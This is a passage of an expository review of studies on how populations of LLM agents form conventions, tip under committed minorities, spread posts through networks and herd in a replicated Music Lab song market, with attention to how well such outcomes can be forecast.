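In Flint Ashery and colleagues' LLM groups, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%. They cite an experiment in which people played a similar game and the critical mass was about 25%. Theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn M, the letter that groups preferred, and Q, the one they did not.

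| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that initially agreed on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The figures are rough. In a group of 24, each agent is about four percentage points, and the 2% is a single agent out of 48. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three rounds instead of five. The other models had to switch within a fixed time, so a smaller minority might have succeeded eventually. Even so, the models differ far too much for the human figure of 25% to serve as a rule of thumb.

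In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used mean-field equations to avoid the problem of small groups. They found that critical mass varies with group size but levels off in large groups. In small groups, it also varies from run to run. Their word lists included eight emotions. In a large population based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from "sadness" to "joy", but moving it back took more than 63%. For "joy" and "anger", the minorities needed in the two directions were much closer, at 21% and 29%.

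Such a gap can arise just because agents favor one word when they have heard both. In the three-word example, suppose that ordinary agents say B if they have heard it even once. Any share of agents committed to B, however small, will then convert a large group that says A. To convert it back, agents committed to A must make up two thirds of the group, because an ordinary agent says A only after hearing it three times in a row. The use of A rises gradually as the share committed to it grows, so a group can reach a critical mass without a sudden change in usage.

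This makes the outcome path dependent. Suppose two DeepSeek populations both say "sadness", and 5% of the agents in one of them promote "joy" for a while and then return to normal. That population now says "joy" and the other still says "sadness", although both have the same model and rules and neither has any committed agents left. An equally large campaign for "sadness" would not reverse the change. Some path dependence would remain even if the two critical masses were equal, since a convention outlasts the push that established it. Because they are unequal, a small accident can cause a change that only a majority can reverse.

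How strongly a convention resists change also depends on which alternatives are available. A group can sometimes switch more easily by adopting an intermediate convention first than by switching directly, although such routes are rare. A group that resists one alternative could therefore still adopt another.

### What changes when agents have fixed contacts

All the groups so far were well mixed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same four models' policies on networks of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents. They compared four kinds of network, with the following numbers of links in populations of 10,000:

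- Fully connected: the well-mixed case.
- Very uneven: agents have 8.6 links on average, but hubs have up to 100.
- Slightly uneven: agents have 4.8 links on average, and few have many more.
- Regular: every agent has exactly four links, to randomly chosen others.

They ran each combination of model, word pair, network and size 1,000 times, or 300 times with 100,000 agents.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs under all conditions. This count excludes the two Llama pairs that do not settle in large well-mixed groups. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in fully connected populations, in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more, but on the regular network "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. In the other, "tall" won at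 least 99.5% of runs in fully connected populations, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the regular network and between 54% and 88% on the slightly uneven one.

These reversals became more reliable as the population grew, so they are not due to chance. A forecaster who assumed a well-mixed population of 100,000 would predict "she" with certainty and be wrong every time on the regular network, for a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The reversals probably happen because both words are stable for GPT-4o, so agreements among neighbours can move the population towards the other word.

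Whether a population agrees at all can also depend on whether its agents keep meeting the same partners. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when fully connected, but they agreed in every run on the regular and slightly uneven networks. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all links before each meeting, keeping only the number of links per agent, agreement disappeared. The effect therefore came from meeting the same partners repeatedly. However, populations choosing between "more" and "less" almost never agreed on any network.

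Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks. GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 populations agreed fastest when fully connected and slowest on regular networks, where QwQ took up to twelve times as long. Llama followed no consistent pattern. The delay shrank quickly as agents gained contacts. With 16 links each, no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long as in a fully connected population, so a well-mixed model may give a fair estimate of speed once agents have a few dozen partners. People seem to find sparse networks even harder. Passaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which human groups formed a shared convention when well mixed but not on random networks with four contacts each.

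### Hubs and critical mass

The position of committed agents mattered more than any other factor in the study. On the very uneven network with 10,000 agents, the median critical mass across models, word pairs and directions was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties. On the slightly uneven network, where the best-connected agents have less of an advantage, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%.

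Most of this difference disappears if we measure committed agents by their share of meetings instead of their share of the population. Each simulated meeting uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 54.8 links on average, compared with 8.64 for the whole population, so they hold 2.5% × 54.8/8.64, or about 16%, of all link ends. The 35% of agents with the fewest links average between 4 and 4.4, which gives them between 16% and 18% of link ends. In all three placements, the typical population switched when committed agents made up roughly a sixth of the participants in meetings. A forecaster who knew only how many links each agent had could have anticipated the effect of placement without simulating the network.

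The effect of the network itself is harder to predict. The next table compares fully connected populations with the regular network, where placement makes no difference because every agent has four links. It gives the median critical mass for overturning the word that well-mixed groups prefer and for overturning the other word.

| Model | Preferred word, fully connected | Preferred word, regular | Other word, fully connected | Other word, regular |
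|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A well-mixed forecast overestimates how many committed agents a convention can withstand for GPT-4o and Phi-4, by more than a factor of two for Phi-4. For QwQ, it clearly does so only for the less preferred word, and for Llama's preferred word it underestimates the number. A forecaster therefore can't correct a well-mixed estimate by reducing it by a standard amount, and would have to run the model's own policy on the actual network.

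### Are the agents just playing a familiar game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups of 24 organised themselves in any interesting sense. They point out that an agent whose word matches drops its other words in the simulation code, which makes further matches on that word more likely. They also described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer models, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing findings about such games from their training data.

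Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models treated the game as a two-player one. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, all the models they tested answered one player every time. Sticking with the first word that works makes sense in a two-player game, but agents who did so rigidly in a group would prevent agreement, because different pairs would stick with different words. They also argue that a committed minority could not overturn an established convention if the agents were following a script from their training data.

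The reply is persuasive about the group preferences and the critical masses, since agents could not have learned from a textbook that groups prefer M to Q or how many agents it takes to reverse that preference. It is less persuasive about agreement itself, which needs little explanation if agents repeat what worked and otherwise copy their partner. The origin of the behaviour matters less for forecasting AI agents than it would in a study of people, because training data also shapes how deployed agents behave. The greater risk is that agents behave this way only when a task looks like a textbook game. They may not recognise such a game when they have to agree on a file format halfway through a long job.

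### From two words to real deployments

The critical masses come from experiments on agents that remember only three or five rounds. In the example where agents follow the majority of the last three words they heard, extending the memory to five words raises the critical mass from 11% to about 17%, and with a very long memory it approaches 50%. Real models do not follow a strict majority rule, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the critical mass could be to memory length. But an agent with months of logs might be much harder to convert than the agents in these experiments, and much slower to switch back.

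Choosing between words is also an artificial task. Most of the results involve two options with equal rewards, whereas one file format or price level usually has advantages over another. All agents in a population ran on the same model, and mixed populations could behave differently because each model has its own preferences.

The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. They include Llama 2 from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and, in *Indirect tipping*, a version of Llama with three billion parameters. The results show no clear trend from older to newer models that a forecaster could extrapolate to current ones. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are successive versions of the same model, but the critical mass for overturning M was 13% in one and 42% in the other, although different group sizes and memories may explain part of the gap. A forecaster would have to measure the policy again after every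 model update.

Reusing a stored policy is reasonably safe within the game. Flint and colleagues compared stored probabilities with 1,000 new answers for each of 64 memory states in Phi-4. Four states differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. In three further comparisons, groups that generated text at every step chose words at about the same rates as groups that used the stored policy. However, the prompt asked for the answer before the reasons, whereas many deployed agents reason before they act. An agent that reasoned first might notice that its partners had all changed their word at once and refuse to follow.

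The number of possible memories also quickly becomes too large to list. With two words, there are 1,365 possible memories after five rounds but about 1.5 trillion after 20. With ten words, there are ten billion after five rounds. If agents exchange free text, there is no finite list of possible memories. To use this method on such agents, a forecaster would have to decide which few features of an agent's history matter and estimate its responses from a sample.

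## Predicting the spread of posts from the behaviour of one agent

Listing an agent's possible responses is much easier if the agent has no memory and sees very little. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies such agents, which decide whether to share a post on a simulated social network. Each agent sees only the post, the number of accounts it follows and how many of them have shared the post. Baumann and Starnini measured how one agent responds to this information, then used the measurements to predict how far a post would spread among 1,000 agents.

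### The experiment

All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt describes a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It includes the post and the number of the user's contacts who support it (2 out of 10, for example), and asks for a one-word answer, yes or no. The four posts were short political claims: that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

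At the start of a run, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents have already shared the post. In each round, the program finds the agents that have seen more contacts share the post since their last decision and asks them whether to share it too. An agent can decline and later share, but it cannot undo a share. The run ends when a round produces no new sharers.

Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network:

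- Sparse: agents have two contacts on average, assigned at random.
- Denser: agents have five contacts on average, also assigned at random.
- Hubs: agents have about six contacts on average, but most have three to five and a few have over 100.

For nearly every combination of post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting shares between 2% and 26%.

### Measuring one agent's response

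The response f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares the post when asked once, given that m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated each value from 200 queries. They did this for every k that occurred in their networks, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the probability was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts reached a 50% probability of sharing once about six or seven of them had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts reached it after between 12 and 18 had.

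A post's content affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of their three contacts had shared a post, agents shared the gun post 82% of the time and the post about stopping migration 2% of the time.

Since an agent may get several chances, the theory needs the probability F(m, k) that it has shared by the time m contacts have:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

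If an agent shares with probability 0.2 at its first chance and, if it hasn't yet shared, 0.5 at its second, then F, the probability that it has shared, is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two chances. The agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a random threshold at the start and shared once that many of its contacts had shared. This makes the model a version of Granovetter's crowd in which the distribution of thresholds depends on how many contacts an agent has. Given the starting sharers and the thresholds, the same agents end up sharing regardless of the order in which they decide.

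### From one agent to the whole network

To predict the whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini used a mean-field theory that Gleeson and Cahalane published in 2007. It gives agents with different numbers of contacts their own terms. Let s be the starting share, and let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = s + (1 − s) Σ_k w_k A_k(q)

where w_k is the share of link ends that belong to agents with k contacts. A_k(q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. To solve the equation, start with q = 0, put the result back into the right-hand side and repeat until it stops changing. A similar average over all k contacts then gives the final share of agents that have shared.

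An invented example shows how this equation can produce a jump. Suppose every agent has five contacts and always shares after seeing two of them share, but never after seeing only one. The equation predicts that 12% of agents will share in the end if 5% share at the start, but that all of them will if 5.2% do.

### Watts' condition

When very few agents share at the start, hardly any agents see two contacts share, so the spread depends on how agents respond to a single sharer. Suppose every agent has three contacts. An agent that shares because of one contact exposes the other two, and each of them shares with probability F(1, 3). Each new sharer therefore leads to an average of 2 × F(1, 3) more. If this number is above 1, the post can spread through the network from a tiny start, as a disease can when its R0 is above 1. The sociologist Duncan Watts published this condition for cascades in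 2002.

Agents share the post about defunding the police 23% of the time after seeing one of three contacts share it, so in such a network it would give 0.46 and die out. The gun post would give 1.64 and spread.

When agents differ in their number of contacts, the corresponding number is Σ_k w_k (k − 1) F(1, k). On the sparse network, it is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. The gun post's number is below 1 partly because about 14% of link ends belong to agents with only one contact, who have nobody else to pass the post to. Agents with two or three contacts contribute 0.71. Agents with four or more contribute only 0.08, so they must rarely share the gun post after seeing one contact share it.

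If each new sharer directly prompts an average of 0.79 others to share, each one leads to about 3.8 more sharers in total before the chain dies out (0.79 + 0.79² + …). A few initial sharers can therefore start chains that overlap, and agents where the chains overlap see a second contact share the post.

### Where the posts took off

The theory predicts that on the sparse network the gun post jumps to 73% of agents when about 1.6% share it at the start, while the reach of the other three posts grows smoothly with the starting share. On the other two networks, it predicts that all four posts jump. The table gives the starting share at which the theory predicts that a post will reach half of the agents.

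| Post | Sparse | Denser | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Stop migration | over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| Defund the police | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

More contacts help the first three posts spread. But the gun post needs the fewest starting sharers on the sparse network, where many agents have only two or three contacts and a single sharer is often enough.

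The full simulations, which called the language model for every decision, mostly followed the theory closely. The smallest starting share was 2%, so they could not directly test the predicted jump at 1.6%. The gun post reached half of the sparse network at a starting share of about 3%. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences from the theory near the jumps to the size of the network, since with only 1,000 agents chance blurs a sharp threshold.

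Repeated runs differed very little except near a jump. The median standard error of the average final share was 0.1 percentage points, which for 100 runs means a standard deviation of about one point. Near the jumps, the standard error rose to as much as four points and the standard deviation to about 40, because the post spread widely in some runs but not in others. The result there depended on which agents happened to share first and how the agents around them answered. A forecaster could confidently predict the final share from most starting shares, but near a jump could only estimate the probability that the post would spread widely.

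The close match is to be expected. Each decision depends only on the post, m and k, so a simulation that draws answers at random from the measured response should reproduce the language model's cascades. Even so, the post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, possibly because of error in the measured response. With 200 queries, the standard error of each probability can reach 3.5 percentage points, and the same errors affect every prediction that uses those measurements.

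### What goes wrong if the number of contacts is left out

A simpler approach would be to measure how agents respond to the fraction of their contacts that have shared a post, average over agents with different numbers of contacts, and use the same curve for everyone. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging their measured responses, giving each number of contacts equal weight. The predicted final share differed from the one based on the full response by 14 percentage points on average, and by between 1 and 36 points across the twelve combinations of post and network.

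The largest errors came from the network with hubs. Only 11% of its agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of the weight in the average because the number of contacts varies so much. For the post about limiting migration, the averaged curve reaches one half when 20% of contacts have shared. Typical agents, who have three to five contacts, reach it at 37% to 46%. The averaged curve therefore predicts that every post will take off from a starting share of 1% or less, but with the full response, they need between 4% and 13%.

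On the sparse network, the averaged curve instead underestimates the chance that an agent shares the gun post. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared it, the curve gives the agent a 45% chance of sharing it too, but the true figure is 82%, so the curve misses the jump.

Averaging over the numbers of contacts with equal weight is crude. Weighting each number by how many agents have that many contacts reduced the average error to 9 points, and weighting by links reduced it to just under 8, but both weightings made the prediction worse in three of the twelve combinations.

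Predictions based on the response of an agent in one large group were even worse. An agent with 155 contacts shares a post once a small fraction of them have shared it. If every agent responds to the same fraction, an agent with three contacts shares as soon as one of them does, and every post spreads rapidly from the start. If every agent waits for the same number of sharers, most have too few contacts to ever share, and the post hardly spreads.

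The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts and the measurement uses that number. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts and made the number of contacts steadily more uneven. The error of the plain average rose from zero to between 17 and 30 points. A forecaster can't correct for this from the network alone, because the error on the same network differed between posts by a factor of about two, even when responses to those posts depended about equally strongly on the number of contacts.

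All these errors compare one calculation with another, not with the language model's own cascades. For the post about defunding the police, the full simulations on the two random networks were closer to the prediction from the averaged curve. The case for measuring the number of contacts is strongest where the two calculations differ greatly, as they do for most posts on the network with hubs.

### Following the majority

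*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) uses a simpler setting in which every agent can see all the others' choices. Half the agents start with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. At each step, the program shows a randomly chosen agent the full list of the others' choices and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt does not ask them to agree.

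Across ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. When β is 1, an agent near an even split picks an option with a probability equal to its share, as in the Pólya urn. When β is 2, an agent that sees a 60% majority joins it 69% of the time, and a large group settles at about 98% agreement. The formula fit every model well except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

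Getting everyone to agree takes a stronger majority force, β. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters among N agents is therefore about N·e^(−2β), which is below one only if β is more than (ln N)/2, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The time to agree grows with the logarithm of group size below the limit and exponentially above it. The formula predicts whether a group will agree and roughly how long it will take, but not which option will win, because the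 two options are symmetrical.

The evidence for the predictions is thinner than the evidence for the formula. De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 50-agent groups with each of five models. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The time GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree followed the theory closely, but most group sizes had only five runs, with three for groups of 500 and one for groups of 1,000. They did not report an overall accuracy score.

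The size limit may have more to do with difficulty reading long lists of opinions than with conformity. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Igor Itkin, GPT-4o's majority force fell as the list of opinions grew. When Itkin added a count of each side's supporters to the prompt, the decline disappeared. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed no decline even without the count.

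Itkin therefore concludes that some models have no critical group size, but he checks only whether β stays above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority. He measured a constant β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. De Marzo and colleagues use a stricter standard, unanimity, which groups of more than about 45 such agents would rarely reach, although about 97% of the agents in a group would agree.

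The agents that shared posts had a count in their prompt, yet their response depended on how many contacts they had. Weak majority-following can't fully explain this. Under De Marzo and colleagues' formula, an agent has at most a 50% chance of choosing the less popular option, but agents that saw 20 of 100 contacts share a post shared it up to 94% of the time. The two tasks differ too much for a forecaster to predict the response in one from the response in the other.

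### Groups that exchange arguments

In the studies so far, agents saw only one another's choices. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents instead exchanged written arguments about political statements and maths problems with two possible answers. Each agent had a persona, which was a short profile of a person for the political statements and the worked solution to a different problem for the maths problems. Agents received messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate inboxes. In each of eight rounds, they read the latest messages, answered again and wrote a new message.

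El and colleagues ran 9,600 groups using GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fitted a rule for the probability that an agent answers yes in the next round:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with h = a × (friendly contacts) + b × (unfriendly contacts) + g

Each contact counts as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The term g is the agent's own leaning, which the rule estimates from the persona and the question. A total h of 0 gives a 50% chance of yes, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The weight a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, while b never exceeded 0.73 and was clearly negative only for GPT-4o-mini on political statements. Agents therefore rarely moved away from an unfriendly contact's opinion, which helps explain why so many groups ended in agreement.

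Since most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, a rule that always predicts no change would be right most of the time. El and colleagues therefore split the agents into four groups, by whether they changed their opinion and whether they answered yes or no, and averaged each rule's scores across the groups. On this measure, always predicting no change scores 50% for the next round. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86% on questions that were not used to fit it.

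The rule scored lower, at 61% to 77%, when it had to predict all eight rounds from the initial opinions. It sometimes barely beat simpler methods. For Gemma on maths problems, using networks that weren't used to fit the rule, it scored 68.4%, compared with 68.3% for a rule in which agents follow the average of the whole group. For GPT-4o-mini, it beat the best simple method by as much as 13 points.

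The rule was better at predicting the mix of outcomes across many groups. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The predicted share of each type was off by about three percentage points on average for maths and five for politics. Predicting a particular group's type is harder because its initial opinions and network do not determine the result. Four runs with the same personas, question and network often ended differently.

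The method also worked with newer models. In groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newly fitted rule scored 80% to 82% for the next round and 67% to 70% for the whole run. However, El and colleagues fitted their rule to opinion changes they had recorded inside groups, so a forecaster would need to run some groups first, whereas Baumann and Starnini only had to query a single agent.

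### What would break the prediction in deployment

Baumann and Starnini used only one small model, so their results are limited evidence about other agents. This doesn't undermine the method, because a forecaster can measure each model's response separately, but doing so could take too many queries. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so covering agents with up to 1,000 contacts in the same way would take about 80 million queries per post. Measuring fewer points and estimating the rest would reduce that number, but nobody has shown that the response is regular enough for this.

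A forecaster can also handle a different network if the measurements cover the numbers of contacts that agents have in it. Clustering makes the equations less accurate, as in the epidemic model, but the forecaster can instead simulate the actual network with the measured response. Links that change during a cascade are harder to handle. If agents start following accounts because of what those accounts share, m and k change in ways that neither the equations nor a simulation on a fixed network includes.

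Fixed prompts are a more serious limitation because an agent's response depends so much on content. Calling for migration to be stopped rather than limited roughly doubles the starting share that a post needs to spread on the denser network. De Marzo and colleagues' formula also failed when they named the options "yes" and "no", since the models strongly preferred "yes". In Itkin's simulation of an economy based on DeepSeek's decisions, asking the model to reason first also changed the correlation between unemployment and inflation, from −0.43 to −0.73. An operator that controls the prompt can measure its effect, but can't measure the response to every post in advance.

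Memory would undermine the prediction most, because the formula for F(m, k) would no longer hold. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of sharing a post each time the program prompts it. If its decisions are independent, the probability that it has shared the post after five prompts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it remembers its first answer and repeats it, the probability stays at 20%. A cascade that relies on repeated exposure could then fail even though every response was measured correctly.

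Itkin found that memory substantially affected how DeepSeek agents changed their attitudes. Past interactions had about 47% as much weight as the current one, though nearly all of this came from the most recent few. A forecaster might therefore need to include only a short history. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding personas first and then history, until the predictions match full simulations of the group. This would show which details matter, but the forecaster would have to run the expensive simulations that the method was supposed to replace.

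## The same song market run eight times

Many websites show how often people have downloaded a song or bought a book. Since people tend to try what is already popular, a few early choices could decide which songs become hits. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this by running the same song market eight times. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, known as Music Lab, with LLM agents.

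### The Music Lab experiment

The market was a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors, mostly teenagers in the United States, could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate copies of the market. In eight of them, visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song. The ninth showed no counts, so its visitors chose independently, and a song's share of downloads there serves as a measure of its appeal.

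Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with 14,341 people in total. In the first experiment, the songs appeared on a grid in random order (weak influence). In the second, the eight markets with counts listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top (strong influence). Each market with counts had about 700 people, and each independent market had about 1,400.

A real market runs only once, which makes it hard to tell luck from appeal. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. Its success could have been luck, or it could have been what readers wanted. Sales figures can't settle which explanation is right, but rerunning history several times would.

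The eight markets had the same songs, all counts started at zero, and visitors were assigned at random, so the groups were alike on average. Each market is therefore one run of the same process, and the differences between markets directly show the range of outcomes. Measuring this range required no assumptions about how people choose, unlike in the epidemic model, where the range depended on rules the modellers had written. Eight runs give only a rough picture, since an outcome that occurs in 10% of markets has a 43% chance of occurring in none of the eight.

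### Measuring unpredictability

A song's market share is its downloads divided by all downloads in that market. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share across all pairs of markets. Suppose a song has a share of 10% in one market, 2% in a second and 0% in a third. The differences are 8, 10 and 2 percentage points, so the average is about 6.7 points.

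Eight markets make 28 pairs. The overall measure, U, is the average over all 48 songs:

U = (1/48) Σ_i (1/28) Σ_{j<k} |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

where p_j(i) is the share of song i in market j.

Shares would differ a little even if visitors ignored one another, because no two groups have exactly the same tastes. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues split each independent market into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. U was higher between markets that showed download counts than between these halves, and the difference was larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A third experiment by Salganik and Watts gave similar results with 2,930 participants who differed in age and preferences from those in the first two experiments.

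The second experiment showed songs' counts and also moved popular songs to the top of the page, so it can't separate the effect of social influence from the effect of position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later work on this question. Hogg and Lerman found that a song's position had twice the effect of social influence, and one repetition in a supervised computer lab found no effect of social influence. The first Music Lab experiment listed songs in random order, so position could not have favoured popular songs.

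### The same market with LLM agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. Each model had 17 markets of its own: one independent market with 1,440 agents, and 16 markets with 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

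The 48 songs were new, generated with the music program Suno, to reduce the risk that the models already knew them or how popular they were. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, and took a single turn in two stages:

1. The agent sees all 48 titles and picks exactly four.
2. It reads the lyrics of those four songs and answers yes or no to whether it would recommend each one to others.

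Every yes adds one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. In the markets with influence, agents see the counts at both stages. The titles are listed in random order under weak influence and with the most recommended first under strong influence. Agents don't remember anything or exchange messages, so earlier agents can affect later ones only through the counts and the order of the list.

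### How far agents followed the counts

Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each market departed from independent judgment:

D = Σ_i p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is a song's share in a market with influence and q(i) is its share in the independent market. D is zero when the shares are identical. If songs holding half the total share fell to zero and every other song's share doubled, D would be log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero.

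Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The multiple fell because people's divergence rose by a larger factor than the agents' did. The agents did not become more independent, since strong influence increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far.

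The pattern for U was similar. Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of them reasoning models, had a slightly lower U than people, while the non-reasoning models averaged more than twice the human level.

U is highest when two markets recommend entirely different songs. The differences then add up to 200 percentage points, or 4.2 points per song. Under strong influence, U averaged 2.9 points for non-reasoning models, which is 70% of the maximum. This means that typically 70% of one market's recommendations would have to move to different songs to match another market's result. The figure was about 37% for reasoning models and less than 35% for people, but only 7% for two halves of an independent market.

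Collecting more recommendations doesn't remove these differences. Hashemi and colleagues also let each agent pick 12 songs instead of four. If this tripled the number of recommendations, purely random differences should shrink by a factor of √3, or about 42%. U fell by 44% in the independent markets, but by only 16% under strong influence. Reducing the randomness in the non-reasoning models' text didn't help either, and their average U rose slightly.

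### The first 30 agents

To test whether early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's share. The first was the song's appeal, meaning its share in the independent market. The second was its share among the first 30 agents in the same market, which they used to predict its share among all later agents. The table gives the correlation for each, where 1 is a perfect match.

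| | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average, reasoning | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average, non-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

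The first 30 agents' choices predicted the later choices better than the songs' appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, they predicted the choices of the other 690 agents almost perfectly, while appeal accounted for about 1% of the variation. This is clear path dependence, since the markets differed only in chance events. For GPT-5, appeal predicted the result nearly as well as the first 30 agents' choices did, so those agents may partly have picked songs that the model would have favoured anyway.

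The low human figure of 0.32 is not fully comparable. Visitors to the first experiment downloaded 1.2 songs on average, so the first 30 made only about 35 downloads across 48 songs. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations, which gives a less noisy early ranking.

### More capable models followed the counts less

Hashemi and colleagues also compared these results with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks. The scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with higher scores tended to diverge less from independent judgment. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second could be chance. The rank correlations between score and unpredictability relative to each model's independent market were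 −0.73 and −0.72, respectively.

With 13 models, it is hard to separate the effects of general capability and reasoning, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, both scored 19. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than every non-reasoning model, including two with higher scores, but GPT-5 nano did not. Reasoning therefore seems to help beyond what the index measures, but not reliably.

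In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, by contrast, more capable models were better at reaching full agreement. The options were meaningless, so an agent had no reason to resist the majority. More capable models may be better at identifying the majority but less likely to follow it when they have something else to judge by. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that it could increase if tasks become harder or agents can persuade and reward one another.

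### Whether cascades correct themselves

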